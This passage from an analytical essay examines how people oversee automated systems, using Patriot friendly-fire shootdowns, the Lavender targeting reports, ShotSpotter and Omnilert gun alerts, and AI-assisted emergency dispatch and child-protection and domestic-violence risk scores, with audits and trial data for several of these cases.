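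It is less clear how much better a well-prepared crew would have done. Hawley calls reliable supervision of a complex automated system "an unreasonable performance expectation" in many respects, because people cannot stay alert through long periods when nothing happens. He still supports high automation against a mass missile attack, where operators who intervene too much could be overwhelmed.

The policy group ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are "largely fixed" once a military system enters service. The Patriot shootdowns partly support this, since the system's automatic mode gave operators few chances to intervene. But the Army could have loaded the Mode 1 codes, delivered the radio equipment, trained crews on false alarms or chosen the other mode without redesigning the system.

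### Who answered for the shootdowns, and what changed

Central Command found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that nobody faced charges or discipline, and that officials attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's failed IFF. The RAF board listed seven other contributory factors, including the rules of engagement and the routes that planners set for returning aircraft. Ivor Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

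The reprimand that Hawley describes in the F/A-18 case was for the tactical director, who had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought it unfair to judge people with hindsight when they had done what the Army trained them to do. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a news report on the official summary, complicates his defence because investigators also found that soldiers had broken standard launch procedures, though the summary gave no details. Whether or not it was fair, a reprimand would have blamed someone close to the launch. The published findings name nobody who answered for the broad missile criteria, the missing codes or the training.

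The most drastic change came straight after the second shootdown, when the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, barred them from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. This prevented further mistakes, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask first. Hawley notes that, luckily, no more missiles came. The restriction was still in place when he wrote in 2017.

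British commanders recommended that every aircraft test its IFF with a control authority after take-off, and that engineers modify the Tornado to warn the cockpit of any IFF failure. Both measures addressed the fault before a Patriot crew had to identify the aircraft. The US Army added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and taught operators to question the system's classifications. But it did not lengthen the training substantially, and crews still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient. According to Hawley, similar errors still occurred in tests, particularly when events did not follow the script.

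Friendly fire remains a problem in air defence more widely. Seck reports in *Five minutes of chaos* that in December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from a nearby carrier and narrowly missed another aircraft.

### Lavender and the 20-second approval

Reporting on Israel's war in Gaza describes many more human approvals, with even less checking. In +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024), six Israeli intelligence officers described a system that scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. They said it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants, and that the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war. The army approved this use after checking a sample of several hundred targets and finding that 90% were correct.

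One officer said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, checking only that it was a man, and that he had "zero added value as a human" beyond a stamp of approval. A separate assessment of expected civilian deaths followed. His check could catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a man using a phone that a militant had given him. The officer called this second error common. At the sample's error rate, about 3,700 of 37,000 people would have been wrongly marked. The real figure could be higher, because the officer said that the army lowered the threshold on days when it ran short of targets.

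The Israeli military rejects this account. It told the *Guardian* that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one. It described the system as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. RUSI, a British defence research institute, cautions in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that outsiders cannot fully verify the claims without access to the military's systems. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) found that four digital tools used by the Israeli military in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, but this does not establish how long officers spent on each approval.

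The IDF and the officers contradict each other about what the system does. Both could be partly right about human checks, since the IDF describes what its directives require and the officers describe what they did. If the officers are right, the 20 seconds had a different cause from the Patriot crew's minute, which depended on the speed of an apparent missile. The officers said that approving a target had once involved lengthy cross-checking of evidence. One defended dropping this for junior suspects, saying they were not worth an intelligence officer's time.

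## Gunshot and weapon alerts in Chicago, New York and Baltimore County

Unlike the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, people who check gunshot and weapon alerts can usually take a second look, by replaying a recording or enlarging a picture. Even so, officers in Chicago and New York found evidence of a shooting after only about one gunshot alert in ten. In Baltimore County, reviewers cancelled a false weapon alert within two minutes, but armed police still acted on it.

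### How microphones locate a gunshot

Chicago and New York bought ShotSpotter, a gunshot detection system from the Californian company SoundThinking. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) describes how it works. Microphones around a neighbourhood pick up sudden loud noises, and an algorithm flags those that resemble gunfire. The software then estimates where each noise came from, using its direction at several sensors and the differences in its arrival time.

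The timing method relies on the speed of sound, about 340 metres per second. For two sensors, A and B,

distance to B − distance to A = speed of sound × (arrival time at B − arrival time at A).

If sensor A picks up a bang half a second before sensor B, the source is about 170 metres closer to A. The points on the map that fit this description form a curve. A third sensor gives a second curve, and the bang came from a place where the two cross. More sensors, or the direction of the sound, resolve any remaining ambiguity.

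The company acknowledges that fireworks can set off false alerts, because they make a similarly sharp sound to gunfire and it carries about as far. One of its employees therefore listens to each flagged recording and decides whether it is gunfire. If the employee decides it is, dispatchers, police analysts and some patrol officers can see an alert in an app. In Chicago, an analyst in a district police centre reported the alert to the city's dispatchers, who sent a car with the same priority as for a gun crime in progress. Officers then searched for victims, suspects and evidence such as shell casings, and reported an outcome.

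The company's reviewer hears the same sound that the algorithm analysed. Unless a resident calls, the first independent information comes from the arriving officers, who may be expecting a gunman.

### What officers found in Chicago

The Inspector General's staff examined every alert that led to a dispatch between January 2020 and May 2021. There were 50,176, or about 97 a day.

| Recorded outcome | Alerts | Share of all alerts |
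|---|---|---|
| Crime probably involving a gun | 4,556 | 9.1% |
| Other crime | 948 | 1.9% |
| "Other police service" | 29,480 | 58.8% |
| Other outcome without a crime | 6,846 | 13.6% |
| No outcome recorded | 8,346 | 16.6% |

Gaps in the records explain only part of the low figure for gun crime. Excluding alerts with no recorded outcome raises it to 10.9%, and also excluding the up to 8,379 alerts marked as duplicates would raise it to 14% at most. The true share could still be higher, because officers sometimes filed a stop under a different number from the alert that prompted it, and they may have done the same with crimes.

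SoundThinking replied in *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* that the Inspector General had audited how the police used the tool, not how well it worked, and had used incomplete data. The company says the tool is 97% accurate, according to Campus Safety's *Accuracy of ShotSpotter Gunshot Detection in Question* (2021).

The company is right that missing evidence does not show that an alert was false. Someone can fire into the air and drive away before the police arrive, and casings are hard to find in the dark. But an officer who finds an empty street cannot tell a shot that left no trace from a firework. Based on these figures, the system's positive predictive value could be anywhere from about 10% to 97%. The lower figure matters more to a commander with few cars, because it is roughly the share of responses in which officers find a gun crime.

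Ignoring the alerts would also be dangerous, since officers recorded 242 of them as first-degree murder and 1,131 as aggravated battery with a handgun. The Chicago Office of Inspector General concluded that alerts rarely produced evidence of gun crime, and that the city's records might be too poor to show whether the system was worth the money. Eight months earlier, the city had extended its $33 million contract by two years.

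### What New York's contract measured

In June 2024, New York's Comptroller, the city's chief financial officer, published a similar audit of eight months of alerts in 2022 and 2023. Audacy's *NYC surveillance tech on shootings gives false alarms 87% of time* reported that officers confirmed shootings after 13% of alerts. After the other 87%, they found no evidence of a shooting or could not confirm one. The headline overstates the result because it counts every unconfirmed shooting as a false alarm. Smart Cities Dive reported that even when the system was at its best, only 20% of alerts related to confirmed shootings.

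New York police officers spent about 20 minutes on a ShotSpotter alert that proved unfounded and half an hour on one they could not confirm. In June 2023, they responded to 940 alerts. Joseph and Carrion (2024) put the time spent on unfounded and unconfirmed alerts that month at nearly 430 hours in *New report shows NYPD responding to thousands of false alarms via ShotSpotter*.

The contract did little to discourage false alarms. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* found that the contract's performance targets focused on shootings the system missed and did not measure how many alerts led to a confirmed shooting. SoundThinking met the targets most of the time. But a company that has to answer for missed shootings and not for false alarms has good reason to forward doubtful sounds. Its reviewers may then prevent errors of omission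 but cause more errors of commission, which the police discover only after sending a car.

SoundThinking objected that this audit, too, used the wrong measures. Counting confirmed shootings does undervalue a system that brings officers to a wounded person nobody has reported. A fairer contract would set targets for both kinds of error and require the police to record whether they confirmed, disproved or could not resolve each alert.

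### Effects on crime and response times

Supporters of gunshot detection can point out that most people who hear gunfire do not call the police. The Inspector General's report cites a Brookings Institution study by Carr and Doleac, which found that only 12.4% of shooting incidents in Washington, DC, led to an emergency call reporting gunfire. However, the study relied on ShotSpotter data, so if some of the incidents were really fireworks, residents reported more than 12.4% of the real shootings.

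Two studies in the same report looked at crime. In St Louis, Mares and Blackburn found that police responses to reported gunshots rose by 80% after the city installed the sensors, but they found no significant reduction in crime attributable to the sensors. Doucette and colleagues compared 68 large metropolitan counties between 1999 and 2016 and found no significant effect on gun homicides or arrests. Sensors may cover only part of a county, so countywide figures could hide a small local benefit, but neither study supports buying the system to reduce gun crime.

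Emergency calls reporting gunfire also fell by about 30% in St Louis, possibly because residents assumed that the police already knew. If so, the city lost some independent information, because callers can report details that microphones don't capture, such as a wounded man or a car speeding away.

Gunshot alerts could plausibly speed up the police response in Chicago, but this is unproven. The Inspector General accepted that sending officers quickly might be useful, but did not measure response times. An alert passed through a company reviewer, a police analyst and a dispatcher before a car set off, unless a patrol officer saw it in the app first. An alert probably saves the most time when nobody calls and the least when several neighbours phone at once.

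On 18 November 2026, Chicago's City Council told the city's head of procurement to award the contract for ShotSpotter's successor within 30 days, or else to give reasons for the hold-up (Lum, 2026, *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*). New York's ShotSpotter contract was due to expire in December 2024, and the Comptroller urged the police to review the programme before renewing it.

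### Frequent alerts as grounds for suspicion

Some Chicago officers also cited the general frequency of ShotSpotter alerts in an area as a reason for stopping someone or for their own actions during the stop. The Inspector General's staff found 1,366 reports of police stops that mentioned ShotSpotter but did not share a number with any alert. They read a random sample of 72 and found this reasoning in ten.

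In one case, a man crossing the street swore at officers and raised his middle finger. They noticed a heavy object in his pocket and wrote that it might be a gun because of the "many Shot Spotter alerts and gang activity" nearby. They searched him and found no weapon. In another, officers patted down a man in a badly parked car, partly because they considered the area violent, and found no weapon. Only one of the ten stops led to an arrest. The man arrested had run from officers and thrown a gun onto a roof.

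The sample cannot show how common the practice was, because staff drew one report from each district each quarter, regardless of how many stops officers had made there. But it does show a use of the alerts that nobody checks. American law does not allow police to stop someone merely for being in an area where they expect crime, though they may consider the area along with other facts. A high number of alerts may be evidence about an area, but it is very weak evidence about any particular person there.

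The count is also a poor measure of gunfire. A neighbourhood can have frequent alerts only if the city has put sensors there, and Chicago had them in 12 police districts. When officers find nothing, they close the incident, but the alert still adds to the area's reputation. Frequent fireworks could therefore make it look as if a street has many guns, even if officers dealt sensibly with each alert. If the resulting stops influence later deployments, the alerts become part of a feedback loop.

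Officers also rarely found a gun in stops that followed a specific alert. They documented such stops after 1,056 alerts and stopped 1,740 people. They patted someone down after 825 of these alerts and recovered at least one gun after 152, or 14% of the 1,056.

### How cameras look for guns

Weapon detection software searches for a visible gun, ideally before anyone fires it. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) describes Gun Detect, a product of the Virginia company Omnilert. The software checks footage from a school's existing cameras for objects that resemble firearms and estimates how likely each one is to be a threat. If the estimate passes a threshold, Omnilert's staff review the image. They can then forward it to the school district's security staff, who decide whether to call the police. The alert may include video, an enlarged image of the object and a note of whether the alert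 is still active.

Baltimore County introduced the system in 2023 and had it in all 165 of its schools by spring 2024. Maryland's Inspector General for Education later found that Omnilert's monitoring had filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged. Fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached the district between November 2023 and November 2025 required a call to the police. At these rates, about 400 of every 10,000 flagged objects would reach the district, and fewer than four would require a call to the police.

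These figures show how much the system depends on people to reject its alerts. Without those reviewers, the district would have sent police after thousands of harmless objects. The figures do not give the system's error rate; Matthews notes that some of the alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look.

Human review cannot help when the software misses a gun, because the reviewers have no alert to check. In January 2025, a student shot and killed 16-year-old Josselin Corea Escalante at Antioch High School in Nashville, which also used Omnilert. A student injured in the attack has sued the company, alleging that the system was running but failed to detect the gunman's weapon. No court has ruled on the claim, but if it is true, this was an error of omission.

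### The crisp packet at Kenwood High School

On 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, was waiting outside with friends after football practice and eating a packet of Doritos. The software flagged him as possibly holding a gun and, according to a lawsuit, put the probability at 90%.

Omnilert's reviewers made the first human mistake. A company spokesman told The Banner that they verified the image because it closely resembled a gun and forwarded it within seconds. He said it still looked like a gun to most people, even when they knew it wasn't one. Allen, whom police showed the image, said, "It looked like a bag of chips." The company has declined to release the image, citing its privacy policy.

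Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the official timeline.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert |
| 7:05 to 7:06 p.m. | Two school safety managers and a police official who works with schools review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct |
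| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives to look for a suspicious person with a weapon |

The district's human check was real oversight. Three people with the right training and the authority to refuse the alert reviewed the evidence and stopped the error within two minutes. That should have ended the matter under the district's procedure, because principals received alerts only for information and the central safety office decided whether to involve the police.

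The principal, Kate Smith, did not know about the cancellation. She had opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. Investigators found that enlarging the image on a phone could make a user miss the cancellation message. The principal told them she noticed the message only after trying to contact safety staff and speaking to the police, who had by then cleared the school grounds.

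The lawsuit alleges that she sent the school's officer a screenshot of the original alert. Because a screenshot does not update, anyone who received it would have seen what looked like an active threat. By the time the first patrol officer arrived, the cancelled alert had become a report of an armed person. The officers had no obvious reason to suspect a software error, although an official in their own department had helped cancel the alert 17 minutes earlier.

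Allen told The Banner that officers pointed their guns at him and shouted at him to get on the ground. In an interview quoted in Tsui and Sottile's *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun*, he said they made him kneel with his hands behind him and then handcuffed him. Officers searched him and found the empty packet. His grandfather said eight guns had been pointed at Allen. The lawsuit alleges that police also handcuffed and searched three of his friends. A month later, Allen was in therapy and avoided the benches where he had been sitting, according to The Banner.

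### What the reviews found

The school district and Omnilert at first said that the technology had worked as intended. The district also said that the principal had followed protocol, but then clarified that administrators were expected to deal with the central safety office. A week later, the district promised more training in its review.

Investigators from the Inspector General for Education found that the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand as well as to the packet. Fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department. The district said that it had trained principals in person before switching the system on, but it could not produce attendance records. The investigators recommended that the district's safety office review how many people receive alerts, that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and that training take place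 twice a year.

They found no bias in the software, because it looks for objects and ignores race. This does not fully answer the concerns of Allen's family, who are Black, because software that ignores race can still make more mistakes with some groups than with others. Allen's grandfather also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students, and examining the software cannot answer that.

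Training alone does little to stop people from missing a message. Charles County, also in Maryland, avoids the problem by sending Omnilert's alerts only to its security team. The team's director, Jason Stoddard, told The Banner that "principals are not security experts" and that his district had had no false positives. He may have meant that none had led to a police response, since he also described alerts about toy weapons. Sending alerts to fewer people makes it less likely that someone will act on an outdated one, but it also leaves fewer people to notice a real gun if the team is slow.

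Another remedy is to send the cancellation to everyone who might act on the alert. *Omnilert Litigation*, published by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the four students, proposes that cancellations go automatically into the police dispatch system. Dispatchers would have to check whether an alert was still active before sending officers, and would tell the officers that the report came from software. At Kenwood, this would have worked only if someone at the precinct had connected the call about an armed person with the cancelled alert. Dispatchers would therefore need to search recent alerts by place and time whenever a school reports a weapon, even if the caller does not mention the software.

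## Emergency call handling in Copenhagen, Seattle and Allegheny County

The officers sent to Kenwood High School had no original witness to question, because software had flagged the supposed gun. People who answer emergency calls can quickly check software's output by questioning the caller, and have done so with very different results. Dispatchers in Copenhagen recognised about as many cardiac arrests without software alerts as with them. In Seattle, dispatchers sent more callers to a nurse line after software began prompting them, but the city does not know how long those callers then waited for an ambulance. Child-protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, corrected many wrong risk scores because they could see records that the software had misread.

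### The Copenhagen trial

When someone's heart stops, a bystander can start chest compressions before the ambulance arrives, but often only if the dispatcher recognises the cardiac arrest and explains what to do. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested software meant to help dispatchers recognise cardiac arrest at Copenhagen's emergency medical service, where nurses and paramedics take the calls. Every second, the software estimated the probability of a cardiac arrest from everything said so far, and it raised an alert when the estimate passed a threshold.

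Between September 2018 and the end of 2019, the software processed 169,049 calls and flagged 5,847. The researchers randomised 5,242 of these alerts. About half appeared prominently on the dispatcher's main screen, and the software recorded the others without showing them. Dispatchers were free to ignore an alert, but if they accepted it, they had to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a physician immediately.

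Most of the alerts were false. The Danish cardiac arrest registry had no matching case for 4,283 of them, and the researchers excluded these from the main analysis. They excluded another 305 for reasons such as a repeated call or a bystander who had started resuscitation before calling. This left 654 confirmed cardiac arrests.

| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests | 318 | 336 |
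| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Mean time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher began resuscitation instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

The difference in recognition was not statistically significant (P = .15). The alerts came about 20 seconds before the dispatchers recognised the arrest, but dispatchers who saw them were no faster than those who didn't.

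The trial is stronger evidence against a large benefit than against a small one. The researchers planned it to detect an improvement of 10 percentage points, but dispatchers without alerts missed only 9.5% of cardiac arrests, so even perfect recognition could not have produced an improvement that large. The counts are compatible with anything from a loss of about two points to a gain of about seven. The same dispatchers handled calls in both groups, and Blomberg and colleagues note that the dispatchers may have learned from the alerts and then done better on calls without one, which would hide some of the benefit.

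### Why the trial calls were easier

Dispatchers recognised over 90% of the arrests in both trial groups, but only 77.5% of all real arrests (their sensitivity). The main reason for the gap is that only calls flagged by the software could enter the trial, which excluded the roughly 166 arrests it missed out of 1,110 in the calls it processed. The software and the dispatcher will probably both recognise an arrest if a caller says clearly that a man has collapsed and isn't breathing, but a confused caller in another room may mislead both.

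This selection does not explain the whole gap. The software flagged about 944 of the 1,110 arrests. If dispatchers had recognised 92% of those, as they did in the trial, they would have recognised about 866, which is slightly more than the 860 they recognised among all 1,110. Either the other exclusions also removed some difficult calls, or the researchers counted recognition differently in the two analyses.

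The trial therefore provides no evidence about errors of omission, and its design also made them unlikely. The software missed a quarter of all calls because its servers were too small for the workload, and it hid half of the randomised alerts. Dispatchers had no reason to be reassured when no alert appeared, though they might be if the system worked every day and showed every alert.

### Twenty-eight extra responses for each arrest

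Across all the calls it processed, the software found more arrests than the dispatchers but raised many more false alarms.

| | Software | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| Other calls correctly identified as not an arrest | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| Positive predictive value | 17.8% | 55.8% |

As with the knife scanner, the positive predictive value was low because the event was rare. Only about 0.7% of the calls concerned a cardiac arrest, so wrongly flagging 2.6% of the rest produced more than four false alerts for every correct one.

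If dispatchers had acted on every alert in the trial, they would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests, 22 that they missed with the alert on screen and 32 that they missed when it was hidden. They had already sent a full cardiac arrest response to nearly two thirds of the 4,283 false alerts. Acting on the rest would have required 1,519 extra full responses, or about 28 for each additional arrest recognised.

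This comes to about three extra responses a day over 16 months, in a region of 1.8 million people. Blomberg and colleagues calculate that it would have increased the number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens by 2.7%. The strain could have been greater than this suggests, because each full response also needed a vehicle with a physician, which would be unavailable to other patients while it attended a false alarm. Recognising 54 more arrests would have saved fewer than 54 lives, since many patients die even when help comes quickly. But obeying the alerts would also have sped up the response to arrests that dispatchers recognised anyway.

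Blomberg and colleagues describe the dispatchers' behaviour mainly as a lack of compliance. They regret not giving the dispatchers more training and want the software to raise fewer false alarms. The software was better at finding cardiac arrests, but the dispatchers were better at avoiding false alarms, so it would be too simple to call their behaviour algorithm aversion. Alerts of this kind are wrong four times out of five, which gives a dispatcher who hears the patient talking in the background good reason to ignore one.

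The dispatchers' instructions were a bigger problem than their scepticism. Dispatchers could either ignore an alert or send a full emergency response, although they still had the caller on the line. An alert could instead have required them to ask again whether the patient was awake and breathing normally, but the trial did not test this. Asking takes a few seconds, so it would be worth doing even if most alerts were false.

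It also does not show whether visible alerts caused errors of commission. The figure of 1,519 combines false alerts from both groups, so it cannot be used to tell whether dispatchers who saw a false alert sent a full response more often than those who did not.

### Seattle's prompts to send less help

In Seattle, similar software encourages dispatchers to send some callers elsewhere instead of dispatching an ambulance right away. *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026), a Seattle Times investigation, identified the supplier as Corti, a Danish company. Danish research had found that Corti's software detected cardiac arrests faster than dispatchers, but with more false positives. Michael Sayre, the Seattle Fire Department's medical director, co-authored the Copenhagen trial.

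The Fire Department signed a data-sharing agreement with Corti in 2019 and at first used the company's AI only to check the quality of completed calls. In December 2023, it began using the software on live 911 medical calls. When the software classifies a caller's problem as minor, it prompts the dispatcher to transfer the call to a nurse line in Texas run by the city's ambulance contractor, American Medical Response (AMR). The nurses can give advice, arrange a video consultation, send the caller to a clinic by Uber or order an ambulance.

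A false alert in Copenhagen could send an ambulance needlessly, but a wrong prompt in Seattle can leave a seriously ill person waiting for one. The nurse questions the caller again and may notice the mistake, but an ambulance she orders may not come quickly. Beekman (2026), in *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage*, reported that in 2022 the Fire Department exempted ambulances the nurses ordered from its time limits and stopped tracking them.

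That year, 71-year-old Pamela Hogan waited more than ten hours for an ambulance after being transferred to the nurse line, despite calling 911 again several times. Her estate sued, alleging that she died without receiving care, and AMR settled the case in the summer of 2026. The AI prompts began a year after her case, so they played no part in it, but they now steer more people towards a service with the same relaxed rules.

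Transfers to the nurse line rose after the prompts began. A Corti news release in 2024 quoted Sayre crediting the technology with a 50% increase, which the Fire Department later corrected to 32%. Even the lower figure suggests that Seattle's dispatchers took more notice of the software than Copenhagen's did, perhaps because accepting a prompt in Seattle relieves a busy service, whereas accepting an alert in Copenhagen used up scarce vehicles. However, the increase may have had other causes, such as the city's growing number of calls, and it does not show whether the additional transfers were right. Sayre had hoped the prompts would make dispatchers use the nurse line at more similar rates, but said in 2025 that this had not happened.

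### A human decision without a known outcome

The city's fire chief, Harold Scoggins, told a council committee in September 2026 that the choice "still rests with the dispatcher", and Assistant Chief Chris Lombard said that the department does not penalise dispatchers for ignoring prompts. Dispatchers can also question the caller themselves, so on paper they have independent information and the authority to refuse.

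Seattle's dispatchers have little chance to learn from their mistakes. According to Scoggins, calls transferred to the nurse line "are now out of our system", and AMR is responsible for tracking them. A dispatcher who wrongly accepts a prompt may never find out unless the patient calls back. In May 2026, the department had no figures to share on whether the software helped or harmed callers. KIRO 7's *Humans must be in the loop* (2026) quoted councilmember Rob Saka, who wanted humans to stay involved "end to end in the journey". Humans do stay involved, but nobody at the city knows what happens to callers after the transfer.

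In a 2019 memo, a Seattle technology officer warned the Fire Department that AI could reproduce biases and affect life-or-death decisions, according to the Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026). She recommended several precautions, including a plan to share details with the public. EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026) reports that the memo mentioned bias based on accent, disability and race, and that the department had not addressed the warning when it began using AI on live calls.

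An unfamiliar accent or a speech disability could cause errors that a dispatcher would struggle to catch. Scoggins said the software can react to a caller's words and to "the pace, the tone, the tenor" of their speech. An accent or disability can affect all of these, and may also make the caller harder for the dispatcher to understand. The dispatcher's check would then be weakest for the callers the software is most likely to misjudge. Nobody can tell whether this happens in Seattle without results broken down by group.

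The department did not tell callers that software was analysing their calls. GeekWire also reported that the city never reviewed the system under its surveillance ordinance, which covers technologies that observe people in ways likely to raise concerns about social justice. Corti advertised its work in Seattle, and The Urbanist listed a Fire Department test of Corti on non-emergency calls among the city's AI pilots, but a caller with chest pain could hardly have known from this that software might influence whether an ambulance came.

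After The Seattle Times asked about the lack of disclosure, Lombard said the department would be open about its use of AI from then on. The department already does better with a less risky Corti product, which transcribes paramedics' conversations with patients. The Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) requires crews to tell patients about the transcription and to switch it off if they object. Paramedics must also check the transcript before the software extracts medical details from it, and then check those details. They can correct mistakes immediately because the patient is in front of them.

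The mayor's office said it was developing a public framework for AI, including a way to reassess earlier uses. In November, experts called for the city to suspend the live prompts until it completed a public evaluation. Officials had told the council in September that the University of Washington was evaluating the programme, but did not immediately share details. The city should say who is doing the evaluation, because Sayre was affiliated with that university when he co-wrote the Copenhagen paper and several of the programme's critics work there.

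Researchers could apply the Copenhagen trial's method in Seattle by hiding a random half of the prompts and comparing how long callers in each group waited for care and how many became seriously ill. They would need AMR's data on nurse-ordered ambulances. Bob Kettle, who chairs the council's public safety committee, wants the city to track those waits, but Scoggins said that changing the contract would require AMR's agreement. The company signed a new five-year contract in 2025.

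### Wrong scores at a child-protection hotline

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has better evidence on how staff respond to wrong advice because of a software fault. Its hotline staff take reports of suspected child abuse or neglect and decide whether the county should investigate. In August 2016, the county began giving them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on records such as earlier contact with child welfare, criminal justice and behavioural health services.

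The score combines predictions of whether the authorities will remove a child from the home and whether someone will report the child again. If a child's score for removal is 18 or more, the software labels the case a "mandatory" investigation. With a supervisor's approval, staff can still decline to investigate.

The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the software had calculated scores as if parts of a family's history did not exist. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* compares the scores staff saw up to December 2017 with recalculated ones, and most were the same or close. The study covers 11,802 hotline reports and leaves out cases in which staff had no choice, such as those the law required the county to investigate.

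| Cases, by the score that staff saw | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| All cases labelled "mandatory" | 66% |
| Cases wrongly labelled "mandatory" | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15 that should have been higher | almost 60% |
| Other cases with a score of 11 to 15 | about 30% |

The tool influenced which cases staff investigated, although the overall share they investigated stayed at about 45% after its introduction. Among cases that deserved the "mandatory" label, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%. Yet staff followed the label less often when it was wrong.

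They were especially good at spotting scores that were too low. They investigated cases that deserved the label about equally often whatever score they saw, even when the displayed score for removal was more than 12 points too low. The investigations mostly supported their judgement. Among the visited families with scores of 11 to 15, social workers offered services to more than half of those whose score should have been higher and to 15% of the rest.

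Staff corrected scores that were too high less consistently than scores that were too low. They still investigated 57% of the cases wrongly labelled "mandatory", and below the highest scores the study found no clear sign that they noticed overestimates. They may have been more afraid of leaving a child in danger than of sending a social worker unnecessarily, and they also needed a supervisor's approval to decline a "mandatory" case. Not all of those investigations were mistakes, because a worrying call can justify a visit whatever the score. But an unnecessary investigation can frighten a family, and a check that mainly catches scores that are too low gives parents less protection than children.

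### What the hotline staff knew

Hotline staff could check the score against what the caller had said, which the software did not use, and against the county's records, which showed the correct family history even if the software had counted it as zero. If a caller described a neglected child and the file showed earlier investigations, a low score would have looked odd.

Copenhagen's software analysed the same conversation the dispatchers were hearing, so its alert gave them another interpretation but no new evidence. They could get more evidence only by asking the caller. Allegheny County's hotline staff had records as a second source and time to look through them, while a dispatcher handling a possible cardiac arrest has to decide within a minute or two.

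Experience probably helped as well. Allegheny's staff had made these decisions without a score before 2016 and knew how to read the records. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* asks whether people hired after the tool's introduction would do as well. The concern is the loss of skill Bainbridge warned about, and a county could guard against it by having new staff assess some cases before seeing the score.

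The software did not explain its scores. If it had displayed the inputs, staff might have noticed the false zeros and reported the fault. But they might also have relied on the neat summary and not opened the records.

The study found no sign that staff used the tool in a way that widened racial gaps. After the tool was introduced, staff investigated a larger share of high-risk cases for both Black and White children, with a slightly bigger increase for White children. Their decisions in these cases did not vary with neighbourhood poverty. These averages are some evidence against selective adherence, but individual workers could still have treated families differently.

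The results do not show that staff could catch every kind of error. A "correct" score in this study is what the model would have produced with the right data, and the model itself can be wrong. Staff could discover a missing record by opening the file, but they would find it much harder to notice that the model gave too much weight to a parent's old conviction, because the conviction would be in the file. Social workers' decisions are also an imperfect test of who was right, since social workers only visited families that hotline staff had chosen to investigate.

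### AI in American call centres

Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reported in December that 42% of American 911 centres were using, piloting or evaluating AI. A centre still comparing products counts the same as one where software analyses every call, so fewer than 42% may have had AI in operation. The survey's 740 respondents were individual emergency communications professionals rather than centres. Several may work at the same centre, and large centres have more staff who could respond. The figure is a rough sign of interest in AI and does not measure how often software influences decisions about emergencies.

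Emergency services use AI in widely different ways. Beekman's June investigation reported that Boston's emergency medical service used Corti to review call quality, according to the company. Snohomish and Kitsap counties, near Seattle, had recently introduced AI agents to answer their non-emergency lines, and Snohomish also used an AI assistant during emergency calls.

Respondents to Carey's survey thought centres should start with routine tasks such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls. Mistakes in these tasks are often less harmful, but they can be difficult to catch. People sometimes ring a non-emergency line with a real emergency, and if an AI agent fails to recognise it, a human may not hear the call in time. Translation can also weaken the dispatcher's own check, because a dispatcher who doesn't speak the caller's language can ask questions but has to rely on the software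 for the answers.

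## Risk scores for domestic violence victims in Spain

Spanish police use software called VioGén to score the risk faced by victims of domestic violence. Officers can raise a woman's score but not lower it, whereas Allegheny County's hotline staff could depart from a score in either direction. Officers reportedly leave the score unchanged in about 95% of cases, which critics cite as evidence that the human check is nominal. However, that figure dates from 2014, and an override rate cannot show how good a check is without information about which scores officers change.

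### From a questionnaire to police protection

Spain's interior ministry introduced VioGén in 2007, three years after a law against violence by men towards their current or former female partners. Police use it everywhere except Catalonia and the Basque Country. According to the Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), which sets out the current rules, police have carried out more than 7.1 million assessments for over 831,500 women.

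When a woman reports an attack, an officer interviews her and fills in a form. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by the algorithm-auditing organisation Eticas, describes the version of the form in use from 2019, which had 35 risk indicators, such as the use of a weapon, growing threats over the last six months, and the man's jealousy or addictions. Under the current rules, the officer should check the woman's account against sources such as witnesses, relatives and documents, and must complete an assessment before she leaves the station. Officers can revise the assessment for up to 72 hours before they send the case to court.

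The software gives each indicator a weight and adds up the weights of those that are present:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ.

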